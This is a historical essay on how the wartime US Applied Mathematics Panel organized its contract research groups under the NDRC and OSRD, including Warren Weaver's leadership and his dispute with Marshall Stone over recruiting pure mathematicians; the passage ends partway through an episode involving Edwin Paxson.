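# How the Applied Mathematics Panel organized its wartime statistical research groups

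## The wartime research system and the Panel's place in it

The Applied Mathematics Panel was a United States government office that ran from late 1942 until 1946. It did little research itself, but paid universities and institutes to assemble groups of mathematicians and statisticians. It brought these groups problems from the Army, the Navy and designers of new weapons, such as which guns a fighter should carry, how a string of bombs would fall across a target, and how many shells an inspector must test before accepting a batch. Williams (2003), in *Improbable Warriors*, counts 194 formal studies by the end of the war, almost half of them requested directly by the armed services. The Panel was set up late and stayed small. It took its rules on money, secrecy and chain of command from two larger bodies, the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) and the Office of Scientific Research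 and Development (OSRD).

### Civilians under contract

Before 1940 the federal government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. As France fell, a few science administrators set out to change that, led by Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organization. The group included James Conant, the president of Harvard, Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Frank Jewett of Bell Telephone Laboratories. They thought the country would soon be at war and was badly short of modern weapons. Bush presented a plan to President Roosevelt on 12 June 1940 (Gross and Sampat, 2022, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*). The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) was formally established fifteen days later, with Bush as chairman.

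Officers had previously asked scientists for the weapons they wanted, but Bush thought science had advanced too far since the First World War for officers to know what to ask for. According to Williams, Bush wanted scientists to learn what the services needed and then advise them on what was possible. He also thought the services' own research was second-rate, run by officers with little appreciation for science, and held back by rivalry between departments (Kjeldsen 2003, *New Mathematical Disciplines and Research in the Wake of World War II*).

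The scientists stayed civilians, working under contract in universities and companies and answering to other civilians. According to Kjeldsen, Bush also meant this arrangement to protect civilian institutions from government interference after the war. It put the new effort in one organization, whereas Baxter's *Scientists Against Time* (1968) describes the British effort as split among many groups and heavily dependent on money that came through military channels. Baxter adds that the British made their system work.

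The separation had drawbacks, which were clearest in operations research, the analysis of how existing weapons and tactics perform in use. British scientists did this work close to the commands that used the weapons. In 1941 two NDRC people came home from England with the results, and one of them, the physicist H. P. Robertson, urged Bush to start something similar. According to Kjeldsen, who follows the historian Eric Rau here, Bush held back because placing scientists beside commanders broke the boundary on which he had built his organization. The services began to form their own teams and asked for scientists to staff them. Bush gave way only in October 1943, when OSRD opened an Office of Field Service. Warren Weaver, by then chief of the Applied Mathematics Panel, was among the subordinates who disagreed with Bush.

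### From the NDRC to the OSRD

The NDRC began with eight members: the four founders, Richard Tolman, a physicist from the California Institute of Technology, the Commissioner of Patents, and one representative each from the Army and the Navy. It had no laboratories. At its first meeting, on 2 July 1940, it divided its work among five divisions and decided to contract research to outside institutions instead of hiring scientists. To find these institutions, it surveyed university staff and facilities across the country, and the resulting list was so useful that people called it "the Bible". The NDRC awarded more than 200 contracts in its first year. Killian (1982), in *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts*, calls the use of universities revolutionary because no American government had previously asked them to manage weapons research.

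A year's work showed that the committee could pay for research but had little means of carrying a device through engineering and development, had no medical program, and coordinated poorly with the military's own laboratories. On 28 June 1941 Roosevelt signed an executive order creating the OSRD, with Bush as director and money from Congress. The NDRC became part of the OSRD under Conant and could only "advise and assist the Director", as quoted in the National Archives' Prologue Magazine. The OSRD also included a Committee on Medical Research.

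The budget then grew from $6.2 million in the fiscal year 1940–41 to $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million the year after, according to Gross and Sampat. By the end, the OSRD had spent more than $536 million on over 2,500 contracts, about 1,500 of which came from the NDRC. By Killian's figures, universities and other nonprofit institutions held over 800 contracts worth more than $330 million. The central staff peaked at about 1,500 people, some of them unpaid, and 30,000 scientists and engineers were working under the system by the end of the war.

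### What a contract specified

Most of what historians know about the contracts comes from *Organizing Scientific Research for War*, the 1948 administrative history of the OSRD by its executive secretary, Irvin Stewart. Stewart was describing his own work, and Gross and Sampat, who rely on him heavily, warn that the insiders' accounts may not be fully objective.

A proposal started in one of the NDRC's divisions (later also in the Panel), whose members decided the plan of work, the likely contractor, the cost and the duration. The full committee voted on it at a weekly meeting. Bush made the final decision, and Stewart's office then handled vouchers, security clearances, materials and patents. The review could take a week. Even that was too slow for some purposes, so contractors usually started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before the contract was ready to sign.

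The government contracted with a university or research institute for the Panel's work. The university named a technical representative, normally the scientist who ran the group. The military office that had the problem was not a party to the contract. It did not hire or direct the mathematicians, and its requests to them had to go through the Panel's staff.

The contract's short central clause required the contractor to study a given problem and deliver a final report of its findings to the committee by a fixed date. Stewart, quoted by Gross and Sampat, says the drafters deliberately kept the clause flexible, stating the objective in general terms and not prescribing a method. The government was paying for work on the problem, with no promise of a solution. It protected itself by keeping contracts short, often six months, so that it could let a contract expire if a group disappointed. There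 was an informal understanding that good progress would bring an extension.

The government paid the costs of the research and also began paying overhead, meaning the buildings, heating and administration that a university cannot charge to any single project. According to AIP's *CRS Report* (1994), a summary of a Congressional Research Service history, the wartime government paid overhead at a fixed rate of up to 50 percent of salaries and wages, so a group with a payroll of $100,000 could bring its university up to another $50,000. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, describe the principle as no gain and no loss to the contractor. Because the work took place in university buildings, the government also avoided moving whole staffs to new sites.

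Ownership of results caused the longest argument. The NDRC's first patent clause let the committee alone decide whether to seek a patent on an invention and who would hold it. Several companies refused to sign because they feared losing the use of ideas their own engineers had spent years developing. After long negotiation, the NDRC wrote a second version, the "long form", which gave the contractor the first right to a patent and the government a free license for military use. The original clause, the "short form", remained in use where the government supplied much of the equipment and staff, and it became standard for the big academic programs, such as radar at MIT. The choice of clause can't have mattered much to a mathematical group, because its tables, memoranda and advice contained little to patent.

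Secrecy mattered much more. The NDRC let its divisions share only the information that their work required. Campuses that had never kept secrets now screened staff and sometimes posted armed guards. The Panel's people wore badges with the vague label "Mathematical Studies relating to Warfare" and sent their reports only to readers in the United States, Britain and Canada with a recognized need for them. The Panel's 1946 summary of its bombing studies stayed confidential until a Defense Department memorandum of 1960. Professors who joined a contract group therefore gave up the usual academic reward of publishing under their own names, at least for the duration of the war.

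### The reorganization of late 1942

By the autumn of 1942 the NDRC's work had outgrown its original five divisions. The committee replaced them with eighteen, each covering a subject such as radar, rockets, explosives or submarine warfare, and added two panels, one for applied mathematics and one for applied psychology. Two special sections handled atomic fission and the proximity fuze, a device that sets off a shell when it comes near its target. Committee members had run the old divisions themselves, but each new division had a chief with a strong record in its field, and the members now reviewed proposals and advised Bush. The official report of the National Defense Research Committee (1946) gives the number of units as twenty-three, which matches its final list and so includes a nineteenth division and two committees that were added later.

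The Panel dates from November and December 1942. Compton had written to Weaver in October to ask him to lead it, and its executive committee first met on 27 January 1943. Rees (1978), who was there, dates the reorganization to 1943 in a talk in *Women Mathematicians Before 1950*, then a few paragraphs later to the end of 1942, which is correct.

Mathematics came late because nobody on the original committee was a mathematician, as Weaver noted in the Panel's final report. The mathematical societies had been offering help since 1940, with little result. Several divisions had formed small mathematical groups of their own. Weaver's foreword presents the Panel as a supplement to these groups, open to every division and available for advice after a study was done. Any division that needed a lot of mathematics, computing or statistics had to send at least one member to sit with the Panel.

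Rees, Weaver's chief administrator, remembered two sorts of problem behind the decision. Some were becoming mathematically difficult, while others were simple once stated properly but needed a mathematician to state them. Requests eventually came from all nineteen divisions, and the armed services soon came to the Panel directly, which its founders had not planned for. Weaver was proud of the results, but he wrote in 1946 that the Panel had started too late to allow "a fully definitive trial" of this kind of organization.

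### Warren Weaver

Warren Weaver (1894–1978) taught mathematics at the University of Wisconsin from 1920 and chaired the department from 1928. With his former teacher Max Mason, he wrote a textbook on electromagnetism that trained many physicists. In his autobiography, quoted in Rees (1987), *Warren Weaver*, he wrote that he could teach, absorb information, organize it and work with people, but lacked the "strange and wonderful creative spark" of a good researcher. In 1932 he left the university for New York to direct the natural sciences program of the Rockefeller Foundation, then one of the largest private funders of research. By the time he retired in 1959, he had directed about $90 million to biology. The historian Robert Kohler, in a passage Rees cites, credits him with choosing the areas of research and then staying out of the research itself. The OSRD contract worked in much the same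 way, so Weaver already had eight years of experience with this approach.

Weaver offered Bush his services in 1940, and in July Bush asked him to set up the NDRC's section on fire control, the aiming and timing of guns, bombs and rockets. Its largest project was an antiaircraft director, a machine that calculates where to point a gun so that the shell meets the airplane. Existing directors used gears and cams. They were too slow and imprecise for fast, high-flying bombers, and only skilled machinists could build them. Bell Laboratories proposed an electrical director. None of its main components had a proven design, and Army Ordnance distrusted anything electrical in battle, but Weaver advised the Army to go ahead. Ordnance made its formal request in November 1940, and fifteen months later the Army accepted the result as the M-9 director. In 1944, working with radar and the proximity fuze,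 it helped defend London from German flying bombs.

Rees says the M-9 director brought down every flying bomb that crossed its test sector. She was Weaver's assistant and friend, and she was speaking more than thirty years later, so her claim should probably be treated with some caution. The M-9 certainly gave Weaver standing with officers and two years of experience in turning military complaints into contracts. It also left him with firm preferences. Like the rest of the leadership, he cared about what would work soon and preferred people who could cooperate to people who were merely brilliant, which would cause him trouble with some of the country's best mathematicians.

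Warren Weaver ran the Panel from New York while keeping his post at the Rockefeller Foundation, which had persuaded him to stay and do some of its work on the side. With two jobs, he could not run the Panel alone, and in August 1943 Mina Rees, a mathematician from Hunter College, joined the office as his full-time deputy.

### Committee, aides and groups

A small committee of mathematicians stood between Weaver and the clients. It met every week, examined the requests that had come in, and settled general policy. Its formal name was the Committee Advisory to the Scientific Officer, though everyone seems to have called it the executive committee. Weaver's foreword names seven members:

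- Richard Courant of New York University
- Griffith Evans of Berkeley
- Thornton Fry of Bell Laboratories
- Lawrence Graves of Chicago
- Marston Morse and Oswald Veblen, both of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton
- Samuel Wilks of Princeton University

Rees's list of Panel members includes Robertson and the mathematician A. H. Taub and omits Graves and Wilks, but Rees does not present it as complete. Five of the seven people on Weaver's list came from institutions that held Panel contracts, and Courant and Wilks led contract groups themselves. The people who decided whether to accept a problem therefore knew firsthand who could solve it and who was free. They were also, in effect, sending government money to their own colleagues, which a peacetime agency would find hard to defend.

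The technical aides did the daily work. They included Rees, Wilks, Ivan Sokolnikoff, Hal Germond and later Donald Spencer, all trained in mathematics. According to Weaver, whom Williams quotes, they read large numbers of British and American reports, visited the contract groups, advised on studies and put the Panel's people in touch with the services.

Close to 300 people worked for the Panel and its contractors. Accounts differ on the number of contract groups. Williams says the work went on at eleven universities and Rees, in her memoir of Weaver, says ten. The talk she gave in 1978 suggests why, since it lists ten institutions and then, separately, a computing project, which makes eleven contractors. Only seven of them were universities in the ordinary sense. Some places also had more than one group. The main ones were these:

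- The Statistical Research Group at Columbia, under W. Allen Wallis, worked on the statistics of air combat and of weapons testing and inspection. Weaver had recruited its core in the summer of 1942, before the Panel existed, as *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* relates.
- A separate mathematics group at Columbia studied fire control for aircraft guns and rockets. McCleary (2020) takes one of its members, the Harvard mathematician Hassler Whitney, as typical of the Panel's work.
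- The Princeton group, under Wilks, dealt with bombing accuracy and with tables of the effect of naval gunfire.
- The Berkeley group, under the statistician Jerzy Neyman, worked on probability problems in bombing.
- The New York University group studied shock waves and explosions. Shields, in *The god Mars helped his fledging endeavor*, describes how Courant led his department through this work and kept its military contracts going after the war.
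- The Brown group, under William Prager, worked on the mechanics of solid materials.
- The Northwestern group, under Walter Leighton, worked on aerial gunnery.
- The Mathematical Tables Project, which had begun as a relief program for the unemployed in the Depression, computed tables for everyone else.

Harvard, the Institute for Advanced Study, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia and the Carnegie Institution, which Bush headed, also held contracts. Late in the war the University of New Mexico took on flight tests for the B-29 bomber.

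The Panel's groups worked at some distance from the fighting. According to the preface to the Panel's volume on statistics, in the report of the National Defense Research Committee, operations analysts in the field had data long before the Panel did, and the Panel depended on them for much of its information. But the Panel had better working conditions and more time, so it could attempt problems that an analyst at a bomber base could not. By the same account, its deadlines were generous only by the standards of the field, and the groups often had to deliver a stop-gap answer and move on to the next request without refining the last.

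## Whom the Panel recruited, and the dispute over it

Work at that pace suited some mathematicians much better than others. Weaver wanted people who got along with officers and engineers and had some feeling for how a gun or an airplane worked. He doubted that the leaders of American mathematics could offer many such people, while the leaders thought he was leaving the country's best minds unused. Steingart (2013), in *Conditional Inequalities*, follows the dispute through both sides' letters.

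Most American research mathematicians before the war worked in pure mathematics, studying mathematical structures for their own sake with little concern for whether the results were useful. William Prager, who led the Panel's group at Brown, recalled a common belief that people turned to applied mathematics when they found pure mathematics too hard. Parshall (2022), in *The American Mathematical Society and Applied Mathematics*, thinks historians have exaggerated this preference for pure mathematics. By one count she cites, 36 of about 204 invited addresses to the Society between 1921 and 1938 were on applied subjects. In 1930 the Society appointed a committee to plan a journal of applied mathematics, and only the Depression stopped the journal. Weaver, Thornton Fry of Bell Laboratories and Norbert Wiener of MIT all sat on that committee, so the people who later objected to Weaver already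 knew him.

### The societies offer their help

A few hours after Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, the American Mathematical Society, which represented researchers, and the Mathematical Association of America, which was more concerned with teaching, decided to form a joint War Preparedness Committee. Griffith Evans, then the Society's president, had pushed for it, and Marston Morse became its chairman. The committee was to help with military education and war research. It did fairly well with education, but Morse admitted in the *Report of the War Preparedness Committee* (1940) that he had found "considerable confusion" about what mathematicians could do in war research and who should do it.

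In July 1940 Marshall Stone, a Harvard professor who ran the subcommittee that prepared for research, sketched how a mathematical service might work. A few well-qualified mathematicians would state each military problem mathematically, then sort the problems by technique and difficulty. The hard ones would go to leading pure mathematicians, who would stay at their universities, keep teaching, and work on a defense problem in place of one of their own. Stone also suggested removing the military details from the hardest problems and offering a public prize for solving them. He believed that pure mathematicians could handle almost any mathematically stated problem better than all but a few applied mathematicians.

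In May 1940 Morse wrote to the Army's chief of ordnance, offering a list of about 100 of the country's more important mathematicians, at a time when the Society had about 2,300 members. He sent Bush a similar offer in July. In 1942 he told Evans that hundreds of mathematicians had written to him to volunteer, and that no more than one in thirty could do what the government required. Morse and Weaver both thought most American mathematicians unsuited to war research, but they disagreed about which ones were suited.

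Almost nobody accepted the offers. In December 1940 Frank Jewett and Isaiah Bowman published a list of six sciences whose members deserved careful consideration for draft deferment, and mathematics was not on it. At that stage Morse asked only that applied mathematicians be considered individually, which did not help his case. Official policy changed in April 1943, when the Panel was already hiring. Colleges were also competing for the same people, because engineering students were filling the mathematics classes. Mina Rees was exempt from the draft as a woman, but according to Williams the authorities strongly discouraged mathematics teachers like her from leaving their jobs.

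### "Mathematics in War"

By August 1941 Stone had lost patience and told Morse that mathematicians should stop "sitting quietly by" while physicists, chemists and engineers took over the government's research. Stone, Morse and Evans wrote a memorandum called "Mathematics in War". They brought in Gilbert Bliss, an older mathematician who had worked at the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground in the First World War, partly because his experience would strengthen their case.

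The memorandum opens philosophically, describing mathematics as "the precision-tool of the human mind", but its practical argument is better. The three men wrote that engineers and physicists usually came to a mathematician for a convenient way to solve a problem they had already set up in whatever branch of mathematics they happened to know. They argued that a mathematician could do more. Rees recalled military problems that only needed to be stated properly, which supports this.

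They proposed a single liaison officer who would learn what the NDRC's researchers were doing and send them to the right mathematician. They wanted him to have a broad knowledge of modern pure mathematics, be highly regarded in the profession, and know mathematicians all over the country. They thought it would be a serious mistake to also require long experience in applied mathematics, because the field was so undeveloped in the United States. Morse would have preferred three officers, and he wanted enough authority to stop "pseudo applied mathematicians" from choosing men of their own kind.

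Morse and Stone put the case to Bush, Conant and Jewett in Washington on 27 March 1942. The meeting lasted an hour. They came away with a promise of an advisory committee, with one member to serve as liaison officer in the NDRC's office. Three days later Jewett, who had now read the memorandum carefully, wrote to Morse that the committee must include some applied mathematicians.

Richard Courant had sent the NDRC a different plan four days before the meeting. Courant had founded the mathematics institute at Göttingen, Germany, and come to New York University as a refugee in 1934. He proposed a consulting service made up of teams, each working on several projects at once, with an advanced training program because qualified people were scarce. He could cite his own group at New York University, which was already overburdened. Within a few weeks, clients had asked it about gun flash, the strain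 in airplane wings, the forces on a dive bomber and the sound insulation of battleships.

Stone's plan would have sent a problem to one gifted person in a university office, while Courant's would have given it to a group that worked on practical questions every day. The Panel ended up much closer to Courant's design, though I don't think this proves that Weaver copied it. Morse was unimpressed, and told Jewett that mathematicians elsewhere were getting similar requests and that only a national committee with federal support could deal with them.

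Jewett seems to have agreed, and a month later he was ready to appoint ten people to a committee under the National Academy of Sciences and its research council. Evans, Morse and Stone formed its executive. Four of the other seven, including Weaver, had a background in applied mathematics or mathematical physics. The committee had almost no influence, and nobody ever appointed the liaison officer. Ward Davidson of the NDRC reported after a first meeting that he could not imagine how practical problems would fare in "the quite rare atmosphere of abstract mathematical thinking".

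In the letter offering Weaver the Panel, Karl Compton wrote that Morse's committee had not been effective, and that he thought this was because it was "too 'pure'". According to Kjeldsen, the NDRC's leaders had not discussed the appointment with the Society or the committee. Weaver asked Compton whether the older committee would continue "or have they agreed to evaporate?"

Compton's explanation is not very convincing. Four of the ten members were not strictly pure mathematicians, and without a liaison officer the committee had no regular way of receiving problems. Davidson's report does suggest that the two sides found it hard to talk to each other, which may be why nobody hurried to appoint a liaison officer.

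### Finding people

Weaver began with an executive committee of Courant, Fry, the Princeton statistician Samuel Wilks and Elton Moulton. Critics in the Society accepted Courant and, for the most part, Wilks. They objected to Fry, who had gone into industry after his doctorate, a very unusual career for a mathematician at the time. In a 1941 article on industrial mathematics, Fry had called the typical mathematician "a dreamer, not much interested in things" and too much of a perfectionist to compromise.

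Rees did much of the recruiting for the contract groups. She needed to know what each person worked on and how busy they were, and the profession was small enough, at perhaps 3,000 people, that she could remember much of this. She had served on the Society's main committees and assumed that Weaver had hired her for the people she knew. Her own doctorate was in pure mathematics, on division algebras. In the early days she had trouble persuading people to take contracts, because they were used to choosing their own problems and found it frustrating to work on somebody else's.

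The Panel was also little known among mathematicians. When Weaver went to a Society meeting in Chicago in late November 1943, about a year after the Panel was formed, he was shocked that old friends cheerfully asked him what he was doing these days. Courant had already advised him to send the universities a notice, partly so that mathematicians would not suspect the Panel of becoming a clique.

In a notice to department chairs dated 10 December 1943, Weaver described the Panel's organization and asked for the names of people who might help. He explained that "top-notch persons" generally found war work without assistance. The Panel badly needed qualified people "who may admittedly not be geniuses" but who were energetic and unselfish and worked well with others. This was probably an honest description of the vacancies, but it was awkward to send to departments whose leaders already suspected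 him of preferring second-rate people.

### The letters between Weaver and Stone

The dispute became public through *Time*, which on 29 November 1943 reviewed a book by the science writer George Gray. Gray, who had used Weaver as a source, blamed a shortage of first-class mathematicians for handicapping the country's war effort. Morse wrote to the editors that the civilian authorities were at fault because they had called on too few mathematicians, too late. Stone, by now the Society's president, wrote to Weaver.

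In his first letter Stone told Weaver what had happened to the advisory committee. He and Morse had come to regard this treatment as a "moderately tactful 'brush off'", and he thought Weaver now had a special responsibility to repair relations. Weaver replied on 6 December in a six-page letter. He said he had not wanted the job and had tried several times to get out of it. He wrote that members of his executive committee had to know the NDRC, the military organizations and the technical side of modern war, and had to be cooperative, tolerant and unselfish. He wanted much the same character in the contract groups. He admitted that these conditions excluded many mathematicians, among them "the dreamy moon-children, the prima donnas, the a-social genius".

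Stone replied that the country's more skillful and experienced mathematicians made up only a small part of the Panel's staff. Weaver had offered to form an advisory council of outstanding people, but Stone thought this might improve morale without putting them to work. He also feared that mathematics would suffer after the war if officials came to value scholarship for its immediate usefulness. According to Kjeldsen, the leaders of the Society expected postwar financial support to depend on how much mathematicians had visibly done for the war.

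Weaver made his fullest argument in his next letter, of 29 December. He named prominent mathematicians already working for the Panel and sorted them into pure, applied and statistical. He thought there were two kinds of mathematician, much as there are pianists and cellists, and disagreed with people who believed that a good mathematician could do any kind of mathematics. Some pure mathematicians could make the change, but not all, and the military users often complained about those who tried. He invented a typical complaint, in which an officer agrees that Professor X is brilliant but begs Weaver to "keep him wrapped in cotton until the war is over".

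Professor X lacked knowledge of equipment and of the physical world. Weaver wrote that a proper training in applied mathematics should include subjects such as the flow of fluids, elasticity, and the theory of heat, which few American universities taught to mathematicians. Weaver had learned his own mathematics alongside physics and engineering. Rees relates that he had also spent about a year of the First World War on an Army project to develop equipment for aviators.

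Stone answered in January 1944 that a large organization ought to have room for difficult people, and that if Weaver wanted talented young mathematicians he would have to ask the abstract mathematicians who had trained them. His main point was that a technician could solve a clearly formulated problem, but most problems did not arrive that way, and for those "quality of mind rather than specific training is the key to progress". He added that someone who relied only on technical knowledge might overlook a new kind of solution.

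Both men therefore thought the hard part was working out what the question was. Stone concluded that the Panel needed the most powerful minds it could get, and Weaver that it needed people who understood the hardware and could talk to the client. To persuade Stone, Weaver wrote out the history of a Panel project that Stone had criticized, showing how the Army's and the Navy's demands had changed while the mathematicians were working. I think this is the best evidence in the exchange, because it weakens the case for the plan Stone had made in 1940. A mathematician working alone on a problem that someone else had translated would not hear that the client's demands had changed.

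Weaver also sent Stone a classified list of all the Panel's studies. Stone was not convinced, and after about two months he broke off the correspondence, calling the difference between them "so fundamental and so profound" that nothing useful could come of more letters.

### Stone's speech

On 13 August 1944 Stone, the Society's departing president, gave an after-dinner speech at the mathematical societies' summer meeting at Wellesley College. He called the history of American mathematics in the war "in many respects a story of frustration". He handed round a chart with the activities of the mathematical profession down one side and those of the NDRC down the other, connected by a single dotted line. Even after Pearl Harbor, he said, there had been for most of 1942 "nothing resembling a systematic mobilization of our mathematical resources". *Science* printed the speech.

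Stone was largely right about the early years, but Weaver was not responsible for what happened in 1940 and 1941. Stone had less information when he complained about the Panel, because its studies were secret.

Weaver had heard what the speech would say, and the day before it he wrote to Bush, Conant, Morse, John von Neumann and others to defend the Panel. He quoted Stone's remark about the hopeless difference between the two men. Stone protested that Weaver had taken his words out of context and asked him to send everyone the whole correspondence, about forty pages. Copies went out around October. Steingart found no sign that any recipient replied.

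### Pure mathematicians in the Panel's groups

Several pure mathematicians did work for the Panel, and some did it well. Saunders Mac Lane was one of them. He had written his thesis in logic at Göttingen, and during the war he and Samuel Eilenberg were also developing the ideas that became category theory, one of the most abstract parts of mathematics. Kirby's *Saunders Mac Lane* describes how he worked on applied problems at Columbia while discussing topology with Eilenberg, who was also there. The biographical entry *Mac Lane, Saunders* lists him as director of applied mathematics at Columbia from 1943 to 1945, on leave from Harvard. He was on good terms with Weaver, but in October 1943 he pressed Weaver to give another able pure mathematician a high position in the Panel.

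Hassler Whitney had studied graphs and the four-color problem, which asks whether four colors are enough for any map, before he worked on fire control in the same group. McCleary treats that fire control work as typical of the Panel. John Tukey was a topologist when he joined a fire control group at Princeton in May 1941. The Panel later paid for part of that group's work, and by 1945 Tukey had become a statistician. In 1946 John Kline, the Society's secretary, wrote to Mac Lane that the war had shown that pure mathematicians could contribute at least as much as applied ones. He named Mac Lane, Morse, Evans and Whitney among "the purest of the pure".

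Kline was arguing against a proposal to give applied mathematicians their own division of the Society, so he had reason to put his case strongly. He also chose successes as his examples, and nobody seems to have counted the pure mathematicians who gave up war work or whom a client sent home. The examples show that abstract training did not disqualify someone from war work, but Weaver had never held that it did. He had said that some pure mathematicians could make the change, as Mac Lane and Whitney did.

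Norbert Wiener was a harder case for both sides. He volunteered to Bush in September 1940 (Najafi and Galison, *The Ontology of the Enemy*, 2003) and spent the next few years on an antiaircraft predictor, a device for calculating where an enemy airplane would be a few moments later. The predictor belonged to fire control, Weaver's own field, and by early 1942 the Army had already accepted the M-9 director for the same task. Kjeldsen, following the historian Larry Owens, repeats a story that Weaver "bent over backwards" to use Wiener's ability, and lists Wiener with von Neumann and Jerzy Neyman among the people Weaver found difficult. The Panel eventually ended Neyman's contract at Berkeley.

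Wiener was working on a gun device, von Neumann worked in both pure and applied mathematics, and Neyman was a statistician, so none of the three fits the complaint about Professor X. Compton's word "pure" does not explain their difficulties with the Panel. Weaver's worry about temperament explains them better, but he was a party to each dispute, so his account can't settle who was at fault.

Stone's other complaint, that the Panel used too few of the best people, is hard to check. Rees thought many of the country's ablest mathematicians were connected with the Panel as researchers or members, but she had recruited a good number of them. The Panel's 300 or so people were not all research mathematicians, and the profession was about ten times that size. Many other mathematicians worked directly for the Army, the Navy or industry.

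There is some evidence that stronger mathematicians would have been useful outside the Panel. Henry Wallman, who had spent the war at MIT's radar laboratory, wrote in 1946 that he had seen "instance after instance of clumsy and roundabout mathematics" there. He said the people responsible were clever and inventive but had never had broad enough training in basic mathematics.

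## How a military question became a study

Almost all of the Panel's work began with a request, so engineers who did their mathematics clumsily, as Wallman said his colleagues at MIT did, could expect little help unless they asked for it. Under the rules of the National Defense Research Committee, a project could start with the Army or the Navy, with an allied government that applied through the OSRD's Liaison Office, or with the committee's own members. The Panel also took requests from the committee's other divisions. Samuel Wilks, who edited the Panel's volume on statistics, wrote that the Panel itself had started only a "trivially small number" of the studies in it. The comparison of fighter guns at Columbia did begin inside the Panel, and grew out of a few people's enthusiasm for two British papers.

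Some requests covered a whole field and others a single part of a machine. In January 1944 Brigadier General Robert Harper of the Army Air Forces wrote to Bush about flexible gunnery, the aiming of guns that swivel on their mounts in an airplane. Harper thought its problems were probably the most critical the Air Forces faced. The Navy had a spring-driven hammer box for use in acoustic mine warfare, and the Panel studied how factors such as the hammer's weight affected its operation. Somebody had to decide what to calculate before a mathematician could start on either problem.

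### From complaint to mathematical question

Mina Rees and the other technical aides did most of the work of assessing military requests. Rees described traveling with people from the contract groups to headquarters in Washington and to military installations. They went to find out what the client needed and whether the Panel was likely to be of any use, and then drafted a recommendation for the weekly meeting. The trips let the researchers who might do the work hear the problem from the client and ask questions that an administrator might not think of.

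Williams says that Rees gave the executive committee the background to each problem, which generally meant putting it into mathematical terms first. MacTutor's *Mina Spiegel Rees* similarly says that she found the mathematics behind a problem and then a university mathematician to solve it. Both accounts may give her a little too much credit. Williams relies heavily on interviews that Rees gave in the 1980s, and the Panel had been meeting for six months before she arrived. In her 1978 talk, Rees said that the mathematical help in the office came from the other technical aides.

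The Panel's final report contains many examples of the change from a practical difficulty to a question that a mathematician could work on.

| The client's difficulty | What the mathematicians studied |
|---|---|
| The Fire Control Division was building a gun predictor around a sphere wound with wire. Theory gave the ideal winding, but in practice the wire had to lie in grooves. | The field that a winding in grooves produces |
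| The Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics needed nozzles for the jet motors that help an airplane take off. | The flow of gas through a nozzle and in a jet faster than sound |
| Cylinders of powder were breaking up inside a rocket at the Allegheny Ballistics Laboratory. | Possible mechanical causes, and experiments to test the likeliest ones |
| An Army gun had to work on the deck of a ship. | The motion of the gun's balancing system as the ship pitches and rolls |

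In these cases the mathematicians answered more or less what the client had asked. Sometimes they found that the client should have asked something else. Specifications for the rear guns of bombers often called for a fixed mixture of ammunition, such as five armor-piercing rounds to two incendiary ones. While comparing fighter guns, the researchers found that the best load against any single type of target is all of one kind or all of the other, rather than a mixture.

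If each hit acts independently, replacing one incendiary round with an armor-piercing round either raises or lowers the chance of destroying a given target, and every further replacement has the same effect. The best load against that target is therefore all of one kind. A mixture makes sense only when the gunner may meet several types of target, and it should then depend on how likely each type is, which an officer could find out from combat reports. The argument fails if one kind of round makes the other more effective, for example if an armor-piercing bullet opens a fuel tank that an incendiary then lights.

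### The decision and the assignment

According to Rees, the Panel accepted a problem if there was a reasonable chance of doing something useful. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* describes the choice as a rough calculation that nobody wrote down. The executive committee weighed what its mathematicians could contribute against the time available, the data they could get and the qualified people who were free. It gave no extra weight to the elegance of a solution. Weaver had already applied this standard in his fire control section, which did not renew Norbert Wiener's contract because his work did not seem practical enough.

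The committee could not judge how hard a problem was from how simple it sounded. Wilks explained that it is easy to work out almost everything about the chance of hitting a rectangular target with one aimed bomb, but the equations for a string of only three bombs yield very little directly. Bombing questions therefore often needed statistical experiments or models as well as formulas, and these took more people and time.

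Before the committee voted, while she was still restating the problem, Rees looked for a person or group with the right specialty who was not already too busy. Her recommendation could therefore include who would do the work, so the committee would not approve a study that nobody could take.

She also had to check that nobody else was working on the same thing, which meant keeping up with every project that might involve mathematics in the Army, in the other OSRD divisions and above all in the Navy. Researchers usually could not check for themselves because of secrecy. Grace Hopper, who programmed the Mark I, an early automatic computer that the Navy operated at Harvard, recalled that people there did not look into other work without "an actual need to know". During the war Hopper was building a library of reusable pieces of program, unaware that people in England were doing the same.

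Wilks reported virtually no duplication between the Panel's work and that of the services' operations analysts. But the two groups took on different kinds of problems, so this is weak evidence that the checks for duplication worked well.

Assigning a study to a group was probably the quickest step. Rees described the Panel's contracts as agreements to provide mathematical services when the Panel asked for them, so a new study in a group's field would not normally have had to wait for the NDRC to review a new contract. Technical aides then followed the work and carried questions between the researchers and the client. The office sent out monthly and later bimonthly reports on unfinished studies, which recorded, as Rees put it, "progress, or lack of it".

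Almost half of the Panel's 194 studies came directly from the armed services. The Panel took on about six studies a month from its executive committee's first meeting until Japan surrendered. The pace seems to have been faster at first. The request about jet nozzles became Study 137, which Rees mentioned in her diary of the committee's meeting on 21 August 1944. If the Panel numbered its studies in order, it had averaged at least seven new studies a month by then, and it averaged fewer than five a month over the following year.

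The count leaves out the Panel's consulting, which Weaver said had grown far beyond what anyone expected and could hardly be emphasized too strongly. In 1944, for example, researchers at the California Institute of Technology were having trouble launching rockets, so Rees went to Pasadena with Richard Courant and Kurt Friedrichs of the New York University group. Courant and Friedrichs made some suggestions, and the experiments that began after they left succeeded. This is Rees's account, and the experiments might have succeeded without their suggestions.

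The Panel did not always select the right problems. Wilks admitted that bombing researchers had sometimes put a great deal of effort into problems that did not arise on a large scale in combat. He was more critical of large studies that continued after combat had clearly shown that other problems mattered more. He blamed momentum and the poor contact that both the Panel and the requesting agencies had with the war theaters. Selection improved as the services learned to tell "merely unsolved problems" from urgent ones. The executive committee could judge whether a problem was solvable, but it relied on the requesting agency to know whether the answer still mattered.

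### Paxson and the stop-gap problems

A system that waited for requests could also miss problems that nobody had sent in. *The mathematical management of uncertainty* describes one example from Weaver's notes. Edwin Paxson, a mathematician consulting at Eglin Field, the Army Air Forces' proving ground in Florida, scolded Weaver and other members of the Panel for doing no work on a certain kind of sight. Weaver was taken aback and answered that the Panel had nothing to do with that sight.

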